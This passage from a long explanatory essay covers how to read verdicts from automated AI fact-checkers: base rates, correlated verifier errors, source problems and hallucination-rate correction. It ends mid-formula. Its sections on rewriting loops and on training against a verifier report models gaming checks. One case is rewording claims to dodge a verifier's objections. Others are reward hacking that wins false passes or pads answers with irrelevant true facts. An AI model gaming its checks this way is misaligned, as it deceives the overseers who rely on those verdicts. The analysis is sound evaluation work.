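The fallacy is to treat the likelihood ratio as the final odds. The two are equal only if the prior odds are 1. A vendor who converts Astra's ratio of 5.2 directly into "84% reliable" has assumed, probably without noticing, that half of the customer's claims are supported.

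### Scores already include the base rate

A calibrated score needs different treatment because it is already a posterior probability. Suppose a verifier is calibrated on a stream of claims, 60% of which are supported, and it gives a new claim from that stream a score of 0.9. A reader who knows nothing else about the claim should put the probability that it is supported at 0.9. Multiplying the score's odds of 9 by the prior odds of 1.5 would count the base rate twice, giving odds of 13.5, or a probability of about 0.93.

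Dividing the score's odds by the prior odds instead gives the weight of the evidence alone, which here is 9 / 1.5 = 6. If 90% of the claims are supported, the same score of 0.9 has a ratio of 9 / 9 = 1. The score is then no evidence for or against the claim, but double counting would raise the odds to 9 × 9 = 81, a probability of 98.8%.

A reader whose prior differs from the base rate behind the score can apply the base-rate correction from the previous section, but only if the reader's reason for doubt is something the verifier did not take into account. If the verifier gave a claim a low score because its date differs from the document's, a reader who lowers the score further for the same reason has counted the date twice.

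Verdicts from the same verifier can also differ greatly in weight, depending on their scores. At the strictest cut-off that Do Rosario and Atef tried, 97.1% of jev's "supported" verdicts were right, which is odds of about 33 to 1. The prior odds in the sample were 1.5 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 22, compared with 3.5 for all of jev's approvals. This estimate is based on only two wrongly passed claims, and the true ratio could easily be as low as 6 or as high as 90.

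### When two verifiers agree

Multiplying the ratios from two verifiers can mislead if the verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Cuellar recounts how a similar multiplication went wrong in the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of murdering her two infants. The prosecution's expert, Roy Meadow, put the chance of one sudden infant death at 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent, but two children in one family share parents and a home, so whatever contributed to the first death may also have contributed to the second.

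For Astra and jev, multiplying the ratios gives 5.2 × 3.5, or about 18. We can calculate the actual ratio from the claims that both passed. The counts for unsupported claims come from do Rosario and Atef, and those for supported claims follow from their totals.

| Verdicts | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "supported" | 206 | 24 | 5.7 | 18 |
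| Only Astra "supported" | 12 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Only jev "supported" | 37 | 22 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Both "not supported" | 42 | 148 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

If a claim has a 60% prior probability of being supported, Astra's approval raises that to 88.6%, and approval from both Astra and jev raises it to 89.6%. If the two verifiers were independent, approval from both would raise it to 96.5%. Jev's approval adds almost nothing to Astra's because jev passed 24 of the 28 unsupported claims that Astra had passed. Adding Astra's approval to jev's helps more, raising the likelihood ratio from 3.5 to 5.7. If jev rejects a claim that Astra passed, the ratio falls from 5.2 to 2.0, though this happened on only 16 claims.

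The two verifiers were both wrong on 66 claims, when about 22 would be expected if their errors were independent. The annotators may have mislabelled some of the 66, and on those both verifiers were right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that some general-knowledge questions that every model got "wrong" in the same way were themselves flawed. But bad labels probably don't explain why the second verdict adds so little, because correcting them would also raise the ratio for Astra alone. If 10 of the 24 "unsupported" claims that both passed were really supported, the joint ratio would rise to 9.4 and Astra's own to 7.8.

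A low count of shared errors can also make two verifiers look more usefully different than they are. When Liu and colleagues had pplx and gpt-6-sol check answers against a source, both were wrong on only 4% of the answers, or 13% of those that at least one got wrong. But the shared errors could not have exceeded about 4.1% of the answers, because gpt-6-sol missed so few hallucinations and pplx rejected so few good answers. Pplx therefore missed nearly every hallucination that gpt-6-sol missed, and gpt-6-sol rejected nearly every good answer that pplx rejected.

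The pair therefore behaves much like a single verifier with two cut-offs, one strict and one lenient. The published figures imply a ratio of between 12 and 15 when both approve an answer, compared with 12 when gpt-6-sol's approval is considered alone and 37 if the two verifiers were independent. When gpt-6-sol rejects an answer and pplx passes it, the ratio is about 1, so the two verdicts together should barely change the reader's belief.

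### Larger panels

Adding more verifiers runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 entailment problems from ChaosNLI, the collection in which 100 people labelled each item. To express how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel has 2.18 effective votes. No number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise that above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

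All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Nine matching verdicts are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear to be, but they are still more reliable than a split vote. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong on 36.9% of items.

ChaosNLI is a hard test for such a panel, since its items had divided earlier annotators, and in some cases the judges may have chosen the same answer as a large minority of people. This explains at most part of the result, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

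The panel's accuracy of 72.0% was almost the same as the best judge's 71.8%, and on three other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely changed the result. However, a buyer without labelled data doesn't know in advance which judge is best, and the panel did clearly better than a judge picked at random, since the nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%.

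Two other tests give mixed results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for e-commerce products, applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations and got about 2.6 effective votes, yet its panel outperformed every individual judge. Liu and colleagues took a majority vote among the three best decision models for each type of error. The vote beat the best model by about one point of balanced accuracy on contradicted and invented facts, but did worse than it on the other three types, including departures from a source. A panel with few effective votes may or may not improve on its best member, but any gain will be limited.

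### Why verifiers share errors

Choosing verifiers from different developers only partly avoids the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that share a developer or a base architecture, but also between models that are individually more accurate. In Kohli's panel, accuracy seems to have mattered more than sharing a developer. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers, and the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharing a developer made a larger difference in *SynthAVE*, where correlations were 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

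Different kinds of models can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared jev, which writes no text, with three language models that reason before they answer. The models graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies on ordered scales. For the 84 wrong grades in which jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same developers repeated 94.8% of jev's wrong grades. For pplx, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

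So the second opinion was least useful where the first judge was most confident, which is also where a reader is least likely to ask for one. But grading is more subjective than checking support, and human raters had disagreed on most of the items behind jev's confident errors. Many of the repeated grades could be explained by an unwritten convention that the raters followed and none of the models had learned. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found a related pattern on a mix of factual checks and comparisons between answers. Jev was right on 99.8% of the items that 13 other judges all got right, and almost all its mistakes were on items that at least one of those judges also got wrong.

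A verifier can also overlap with the model that wrote the text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which language models rated their own answers, or those of related models, more highly than others. One proposed cause is familiarity, since a judge tends to favour text to which it assigns high probability. Some of this preference may be deserved, because a strong model's answers often are better, and some of the studies use tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Most of this research tests which answer a judge prefers, not whether it can tell if a source supports a claim, so the size of the effect on verification is uncertain.

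Suppose the effect raised the share of unsupported claims that Astra passed from 14% to 28% when a related model had written them, while Astra still passed 73% of supported ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass for those claims would then be 2.6 instead of 5.2. An operator who checks one model's answers with another model from the same company should measure the error rates for that exact pair.

### Rewriting until the text passes

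The ratios so far assume that the verifier sees each claim once. Many systems instead send a rejected answer back to the model for rewriting and check it again, stopping when it passes. Suppose a claim remains unsupported through every rewording, and each version has an independent 14% chance of getting past Astra. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is

1 − (1 − 0.14)^5 = 0.53.

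A supported claim passes within five attempts 99.9% of the time, so the ratio falls from 5.2 to 0.999 / 0.53, or 1.9.

| Attempts allowed | Supported claims that pass | Unsupported claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of support after passing, from a prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14% | 5.2 | 89% |
| 2 | 93% | 26% | 3.5 | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 37% | 2.7 | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 53% | 1.9 | 74% |
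| 10 | 100% | 78% | 1.3 | 66% |

The same calculation applies if a system writes several answers at once and publishes one that passes.

Real attempts are not independent, so the false-verification rate can be lower or higher than independence would predict. If a verifier's mistakes depend mainly on a claim's content, rewording will seldom change the verdict, and the rate will stay closer to 14%. If the model is given the verifier's objections, it can reword the claim to avoid them, for example with a vaguer verb, and may pass more often than independent attempts would. Rewriting can also repair the claim, which is normally its purpose. A loop that raises the share of supported claims from 60% to 80% may well produce better text overall, even though a pass after several attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Readers who see only the final tick can't tell how many attempts came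 before it, so developers who display a tick should record the number of attempts.

### Training against a verifier

Training a model with a verifier's verdicts as the reward repeats this selection many thousands of times. To measure what happens to the verdicts, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it whenever a verifier decided that an answer met a written criterion. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models whether the answers really met the criteria that the verifier had newly judged as met.

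With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of new passes that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share ranged from 15% to 21% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. These shares are probably too low, because they leave out every pass that any of the three accepted.

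Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted only 10.3% of the medical criteria, as judged by the majority of the stronger models. Its error rate on ordinary text was therefore a poor guide to how unreliable its approvals would become once a model had learned from them. It made the familiar mistakes of accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, assuming things the answer had not stated, or accepting a related but different point. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often. A verifier that checks claims against documents can also make these mistakes, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test one.

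A stronger verifier limited this damage, but the criteria still left things out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges who applied the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without criteria preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct.

Rewards for factuality have the same weakness. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models using VeriScore, which extracts checkable claims from an answer and compares them with web search results. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the model learned to write short answers with little detail, because one supported claim scores as well as fifty. When they also rewarded detail, a model could still score well by adding correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one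 model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Each fact could deserve its "supported" verdict, and the answer would still be of little use.

Chen and colleagues closed both loopholes by adding terms to the reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number that are supported, and B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of overall quality. Averaged over six benchmarks, the trained model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts, with no loss of helpfulness. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also found that models trained on VeriScore drifted toward irrelevant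 or trivially true statements. It replaced the graded score with a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved documents, which corrected errors while keeping relevant detail.

It is less certain whether such gains hold up. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to reward their model and to test it, though they used a faster version for training and the original program for testing. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained one base model with each of five such methods, including that of Chen and colleagues, and found almost no improvement over the untrained model on a common set of tests. Their run of Chen and colleagues' method used a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence against that method in particular. A model trained with one of the other methods had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, but only because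 it had learned to give answers of a few words, averaging 0.4 supported claims each.

Amatya and colleagues also checked 300 claims by hand. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected, so training had not filled these answers with unsupported claims that VeriScore passed. But about two-fifths of the longer answers contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question, and the reward for Chen and colleagues' method rose with the number of such claims. Removing irrelevant claims from the count lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. After training, a "supported" verdict can therefore still be good evidence about a single claim even when the average of many verdicts has become a poor measure of the answer.

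An operator can guard against both problems by keeping one verifier out of the training or rewriting and using it only to check the results. That verifier has to be better than the one used in training or rewriting, not just different, because Astra and jev passed many of the same unsupported claims. Having people label a random sample of the texts that passed is safer still. If 300 of 400 sampled claims are supported, the odds for a passed claim from that system are about 3 to 1, whatever ratio the verifier achieved on a benchmark.

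## Why is a supported claim not the same as a true one?

Verdicts can make it very likely that a claim is supported, but most readers want to know whether it is true. That takes a second step:

P(true) = P(true | supported) × P(supported) + P(true | unsupported) × P(unsupported)

Suppose Astra's approval has raised the probability that a claim is supported from 60% to 89%. Assume, for illustration, that 95% of the claims the source supports are true, and that half of the claims it doesn't support are true anyway. The claim is then true with probability 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.90. If only 70% of the claims the source supports are true, the probability falls to 0.68. A perfect verifier would raise these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.70, a gain of only two points with the less reliable source. An operator using that source would therefore do better to look for a more reliable one than to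 improve the verifier.

The 95% has to hold for the claims the verifier passes, which may be less reliable than the source as a whole. An encyclopedia could be right about nearly everything but wrong about the few living people whose enemies edit their pages.

### Sources that are wrong, old or planted

Physicists once reported that the nucleus niobium-86 has a long-lived excited state with a half-life of about 56 seconds. Later work showed that the state doesn't exist, but a verifier that reads only the original report should still answer "supported". *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this claim in a test set of 718 claims, along with 47 about published planets that astronomers later rejected.

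Hospital records contain errors too. The verifier in *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks medical summaries against a patient's record and treats everything in the record as true. The paper points out that clinicians copy outdated text into new notes. Even after someone corrects a misdiagnosis, the old note stays in the record, where the verifier can still find it.

A source can also be correct when published and later go out of date. If a government raises a benefit in April, last year's web page still supports last year's rate. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found that they sometimes gave outdated information as current. A verifier that checked those answers against similarly outdated pages would approve them.

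Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, note that planted evidence can manipulate fact-verification systems. For example, a company could claim in a dozen online articles that its supplement cures insomnia, and a verifier that searches the web for the claim would probably find those articles first.

### Evidence that the search missed

In the study by Chung and colleagues, one model-written summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. According to nursing notes, the patient was intubated for a procedure, and VeriFact rejected the claim. If it had retrieved only notes about the shock and the breathing tube, the claim could easily have looked supported. Giving VeriFact more facts from the record changed a significant share of its verdicts, usually towards the clinicians' answer. Its accuracy was still rising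 at 50 facts per claim, the most the hardware allowed.

The rule for combining scores from several documents can have the same effect as a poor search. MiniCheck keeps a claim's highest score from any document, so one supporting passage outweighs any number of contradicting passages.

Ai and colleagues tested how well a model can judge claims from a few documents instead of the whole literature. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 406 claims from molecular biology and compared its verdicts with labels derived from expert-curated databases. The model matched 60.3% of the labels when given one abstract chosen by an expert, and 52.2% when given five abstracts from an ordinary search. Most of its errors were the opposite of the one in the intubation example, because it tended to treat a failure to find support as a refutation. Their own system, which searches repeatedly and records what it finds,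 matched about 78% of the same labels. On claims about nuclear states, the system matched only 52%, partly because it often declined to answer, and no other system in the comparison did better.

### Claims that change when a program splits them

A verifier may correctly check a claim that the text never made. Suppose an article says that "Dr Lee replaced Dr Shah after she resigned", meaning that Shah resigned. A program that splits the sentence into separate claims might write "Dr Lee resigned". If the source records that Lee also resigned ten years later, it supports the new claim, and the verifier never checks whether Shah resigned.

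Other fragments have no clear meaning. Seo and colleagues found "This is not considered overpopulation" among the benchmark claims they collected, with nothing to show what "this" meant. They used a language model to screen for such problems, and it removed about 42% of the claims. *TriQua* (2026) includes a similar screen for fragments. If a source names two conferences "and other conferences", a fragment that mentions only "other conferences" fails, because only the source shows which conferences "other" excludes.

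Splitting a list into separate claims can produce absurd ones. A summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions for which they had shown no evidence. From this list, the program produced the claim that the heart ultrasound "showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis", an infection around the eye. The claim is true only in the sense that a heart ultrasound cannot show that infection.

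Losing a qualifier is probably more dangerous, because the fragments still look sensible. Take the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in children. One study might show that it lowers blood pressure in adults, and another might test its safety in children. If a program checks "the drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug was tested in children" separately, both are supported, but neither study supports the original claim.

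Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, call this patchwork aggregation. They had small open models look separately for evidence of who, what, when, where, why and how. On a set of claims about Wikipedia, this reduced one model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. They also tested whether the passages models cited entailed the claims. In one case, a model's verdicts were 67.4% accurate, but an entailment classifier accepted the cited passage for only 29.7% of its "supports" verdicts. The classifier may have rejected some good passages, but a gap that large suggests that many correct verdicts rested on poor evidence.

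### Texts that mislead, and questions without an answer

A text can leave readers with a false belief even when every claim in it is supported. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who left her violent boyfriend, Mike, and later went out with another man, John. If a writer puts the outing with John first, it seems to have provoked Mike's violence, although each event did happen.

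Zheng and colleagues made such reorderings from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, and tested whether verifiers scored the truthful version higher. GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 0.64 when it judged whole texts, but only 0.50, no better than chance, when it checked atomic facts one at a time by the FActScore method. Newer models may do better with whole texts, but a method that discards the order of events can't detect a false order. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which also checks the sequence, scored more than eight points higher than earlier methods that check small units.

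Leaving things out can also mislead. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that mislead readers by omitting background, and found that open models often failed to compare the preview with the full article. VeriFact doesn't check for omissions, so a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy could get a perfect score.

A claim can also cite a real study but exaggerate its findings. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 such claims about health, providing the full studies. With a detailed prompt, GPT-5 labeled 74.6% of the claims incorrect and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 44.6% incorrect. With a shorter prompt, GPT-5 labeled only 32.5% incorrect. A verifier's verdict therefore seems to depend heavily on its instructions when a claim draws a broader conclusion than the study supports.

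Some claims have no agreed answer. Suppose unemployment was 4.8% a year ago, 5.2% last quarter and 5.0% now. "Unemployment is falling" is right compared with last quarter but wrong compared with a year ago, and later revisions to the figures could change either answer. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted formal way to fix the period that such a claim covers. A "supported" verdict therefore depends on a particular period, which the verifier usually doesn't report.

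### How reliable are the people?

Researchers measure verifiers against human judgements, which are themselves uncertain. A version of MiniCheck scored 0.7 points higher than o1, an older OpenAI model, before Seo and colleagues corrected the benchmark labels, and 4.2 points lower afterwards. These scores average the F1 for each of the two labels, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. This correction may favour large general models, since people inspected only labels that such models had disputed.

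Even careful readers found the inspection difficult. Two annotators went through each of 344 disputed examples and at first agreed on only 52.4%. Many of the examples they finally classed as ambiguous depended on missing context or vague wording. About a fifth depended on background knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Whether an annotator marks that claim as supported might depend on whether they follow football.

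Chung and colleagues compared their verifier with doctors. They split summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays into 13,290 statements, and three clinicians judged whether the record supported each one. The table shows the results for summaries written by a language model.

| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the final human label | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
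| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the two columns measure different things. The final label comes from a majority vote, with further review of difficult cases, so it contains fewer errors than one clinician's answers. If clinicians made independent errors, two who agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims would each be right about 94% of the time. On sentences, each would be right about 92% of the time. By that estimate, VeriFact is about as good as a single clinician on sentences and worse on atomic claims.

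The human labels are also least reliable for the claims that matter most, those that may be errors. Among atomic claims that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement was 34%, about what would result if two of the three clinicians always agreed and the third always differed. Selecting for that label guarantees some disagreement, but the clinicians evidently struggled to agree on what counts as an error.

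News is harder to verify because the evidence may not exist yet. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) presents RealTiCheck, a system that searches the web and measures how much of the evidence supports a claim. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims less than a day old. When RealTiCheck required 75% of the evidence to be supportive, its verified precision was 88%, so the fact-checkers did not consider about one in eight of its approved claims supported. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance of precision and sensitivity, with an F1 of 0.83 for the "supported" label. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, RealTiCheck reached 0.87.

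The fact-checkers worked from the evidence available at the time, so the study is a good test of whether RealTiCheck interprets early reports as professionals do. It doesn't measure how many of the claims turned out to be true.

### When a verdict comes close to proof

For a narrow enough claim, an automated check can leave very little doubt. If a company's filing gives its revenue as $4.2 million, an exact match proves that the filing contains that number. A program can also do the arithmetic for a claim about growth. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which takes figures from financial filings and passes the claim to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. With no failures in 600, its false-verification rate on such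 claims is probably below 0.5%. A claim that matches the filing could still be false, because the filing itself could be fraudulent. Bibliographic databases also have gaps, so a failed match there proves much less than a successful one.

Running a program is stronger evidence that it works than reading a description of it. But a test covers only the cases it runs, and a program can pass without solving the problem, for instance by looking up the expected answers in a file. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that their system identified solutions that had wrongly passed a benchmark's official tests.

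Formal methods go further, because a solver can prove that a conclusion follows from a set of rules in every case. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such a service for checking chatbots against company policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a policy under which full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months may take parental leave. In logical form the rule is

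(full-time AND months employed > 12) → eligible.

An employee writes to a chatbot that she works full-time and has been employed for 18 months, and it tells her she is eligible. Language models translate the exchange into "full-time = true, months employed = 18, eligible = true". The solver then proves that the third statement follows from the first two and returns the verdict "valid".

The proof covers only the last step. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors and reduces the risk by having several language models translate the same text. The confidence score is the share of models that agree, not the probability that the translation is right, because the models may share a misreading. Language models also extract the rules from the company's documents, so a customer has to check the rules as well.

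The check can't test anything the policy has no variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if the policy has no variable for a fake note. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural* (2025) presents the method and reports soundness above 99% on datasets it was not trained on. A solver's inferences would always be sound, so the shortfall presumably comes mainly from translating the text into logic.

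### Errors in translation

Mathematicians have studied this translation problem in detail because they use Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In a correct translation, there is some point whose value is at least as large as the value at every other point. If a model reverses the order of "some point" and "every point", the statement becomes that for every point, there is some point whose value is at least as large. This is trivially true, because each point's value is at least as large as itself. Lean would accept a proof of it, and someone who saw only the certificate would think the real theorem had been proved.

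Translations into Lean are often well-formed but wrong in meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent translated 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning by two language models. The check was strict and rejected some good translations, so the true gap is probably smaller than 29.5 points.

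Translation errors may also favour approval. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that checks students' proofs. Experts found it had mistranslated 2% of correct steps but 18% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The system corrected the mistake because Lean would not otherwise accept the statement, and then checked a step the student hadn't written. A company's policy checker could do the same if its language models silently corrected a chatbot's error before the solver checked it.

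One way to catch these errors is to translate the logic back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) translated Texas laws into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then used a solver to test whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. A pass is useful evidence, but a model that mistranslates a law the same way each time will also pass.

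Kekatos and colleagues argue that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, because it survives scrutiny that an ordinary prediction would not. That seems right when readers see only the certificate. If they can also see the translation, a formal check has an advantage, since anyone can compare "months employed = 18" with the employee's message, while few people could find the error behind a score of 0.93. *Position* (2026) argues that language models should propose and translate while a formal checker makes the final decision, because even strong learned verifiers accept too many wrong answers to meet the paper's limit of 1%.

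### Keeping "supported" apart from "verified"

A verdict scale can show readers how strong the evidence is. Sun and colleagues' system, which checks the work of AI agents on computer tasks, has five verdicts for the final result:

| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check succeeds with conclusive evidence, and at least one examines the finished work itself |
| Supported | Every check succeeds and at least one examines the finished work, but some evidence is limited |
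| Partial | No check fails, but some are impossible to carry out |
| Unverified | A check breaks down, or all the evidence comes from the agent's own activity log |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a requirement is not met |

If an agent's log shows that it saved a file, for example, the log alone isn't enough for a verdict of "verified" or even "supported", because a check has to find the file. Ordinary program code computes the verdict from the check results, so no language model can issue a pass directly. But language models still choose the checks and review the evidence, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement can produce a wrong certificate.

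An agent made five attempts at each of 36 tasks, and on every task some attempts succeeded and others failed. The system picked a successful attempt on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same language model to give scores. This result supports the whole design, including running the checks, rather than the five labels in particular.

A document verifier could use a similar scale. It might label a drug dose "supported" if it matches a doctor's note, and "verified" only if it also matches the pharmacy's dispensing record. The labels would need definitions, because the same word can mean different things on other scales. Kekatos and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers use their own scales, including one with six points and another with five, and have no agreed way to convert between them.

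### When an automated check is enough

The best argument for relying on automated checks in routine work is that without them there would often be no check at all. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on three readings of 13,290 statements, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that speed, checking a summary with 30 claims would take more than an hour. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for that at every discharge, and a tired doctor skimming the summary may well do worse than VeriFact.

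The argument for treating a supported claim as true is strongest when the source determines what is true. If a shop's current returns policy allows 30 days, customers have 30 days, so a claim that the policy supports is true. The remaining risk is that the verifier makes a mistake. The shop can measure how often that happens on a labelled sample, and each mistake costs it one refund, so paying a person to check every answer would waste money.

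A patient's record doesn't prove what is wrong with the patient, and some medical mistakes can't be undone. A hospital might reasonably let a verifier check most of a summary and have a doctor confirm the doses, allergies and diagnoses. The doctor should also check the summary for anything missing.

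## Can a verifier's verdicts be added up into a hallucination rate?

A company can run a verifier over thousands of its chatbot's claims and publish the share rejected as a hallucination rate. That figure can be badly wrong even if the verifier is fairly good. By the earlier calculation, GPT-6 Astra accepts 73.4% of supported claims (its sensitivity) and rejects 85.9% of unsupported ones (its specificity). Suppose a chatbot's sources fail to support 5% of its claims. Out of 1,000 claims, Astra would reject about 43 of the 50 unsupported ones, but also about 253 of the 950 supported ones. The published rate would be 29.6%, about six times the true rate. If the developer then cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the published rate would fall only to 27.2%.

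*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where wrongly flagged posts cause most of the error when real violations are rare. With Astra, the bias changes direction if fewer than about 35% of claims are supported, because the unsupported claims it passes then outnumber the supported claims it rejects. The published rate is then too low.

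Verifiers can also produce very different hallucination rates from the same text. Liu and colleagues ran three verifiers with nearly identical balanced accuracy on 2,675 RAGTruth answers, 35% of which contained hallucinations. Based on their error rates, pplx would flag 26% of the answers, jev 37% and gpt-6-sol 52%. Jev comes close to the true rate because its false alarms and missed hallucinations nearly cancel on this dataset. If only 5% of the answers contained hallucinations, jev would flag 18% at the same error rates.

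### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the verifier's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the share of claims it passes. Let θ be the share of claims that are supported and p the share that the verifier passes. The passed claims are a mixture of supported claims that it rightly passes and unsupported claims that it wrongly passes:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

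p = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Astra passed 49.7% of its 495 test claims. The correction gives (0.497 + 0.859 − 1) / 0.593 = 60.0%, which is the true share. This match was guaranteed because the error rates came from the same claims, so it doesn't test the method. If Astra passes 70% of the claims from a new chatbot, the corrected share is 0.559 / 0.593 = 94%, and the estimated hallucination rate is about 6% rather than the uncorrected 30%.

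With these error rates, Astra should pass between 14.1% of claims (if none are supported) and 73.4% (if all are). Correcting a pass rate of 80% would imply that 111% of claims are supported. In a large sample, an impossible result like this is a sign that the error rates don't fit the claims being checked.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that does worse than guessing. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets that Do Rosario and Atef used, Astra's balanced accuracy was 46.1%, so J was −0.078 and a higher pass rate would lower the estimated share of supported claims. That sample had only eight unsupported claims, which is too few to base a correction on, and the negative value may be due to chance.

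### Small errors become large ones

Dividing by 0.593 multiplies any error in the pass rate by 1.7. An error in the sensitivity can distort the estimate just as much. With a pass rate of 70%, the estimated hallucination rate is 6% if Astra's sensitivity is 0.734, zero if it is 0.70, and 12.5% if it is 0.78. The test is compatible with all three sensitivities, because it included only 297 supported claims, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.78. The specificity hardly matters here because few of the claims are unsupported, so changing it by one point moves the estimate by only a tenth of a point.

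Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes these uncertainties. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

(1/J) × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ],

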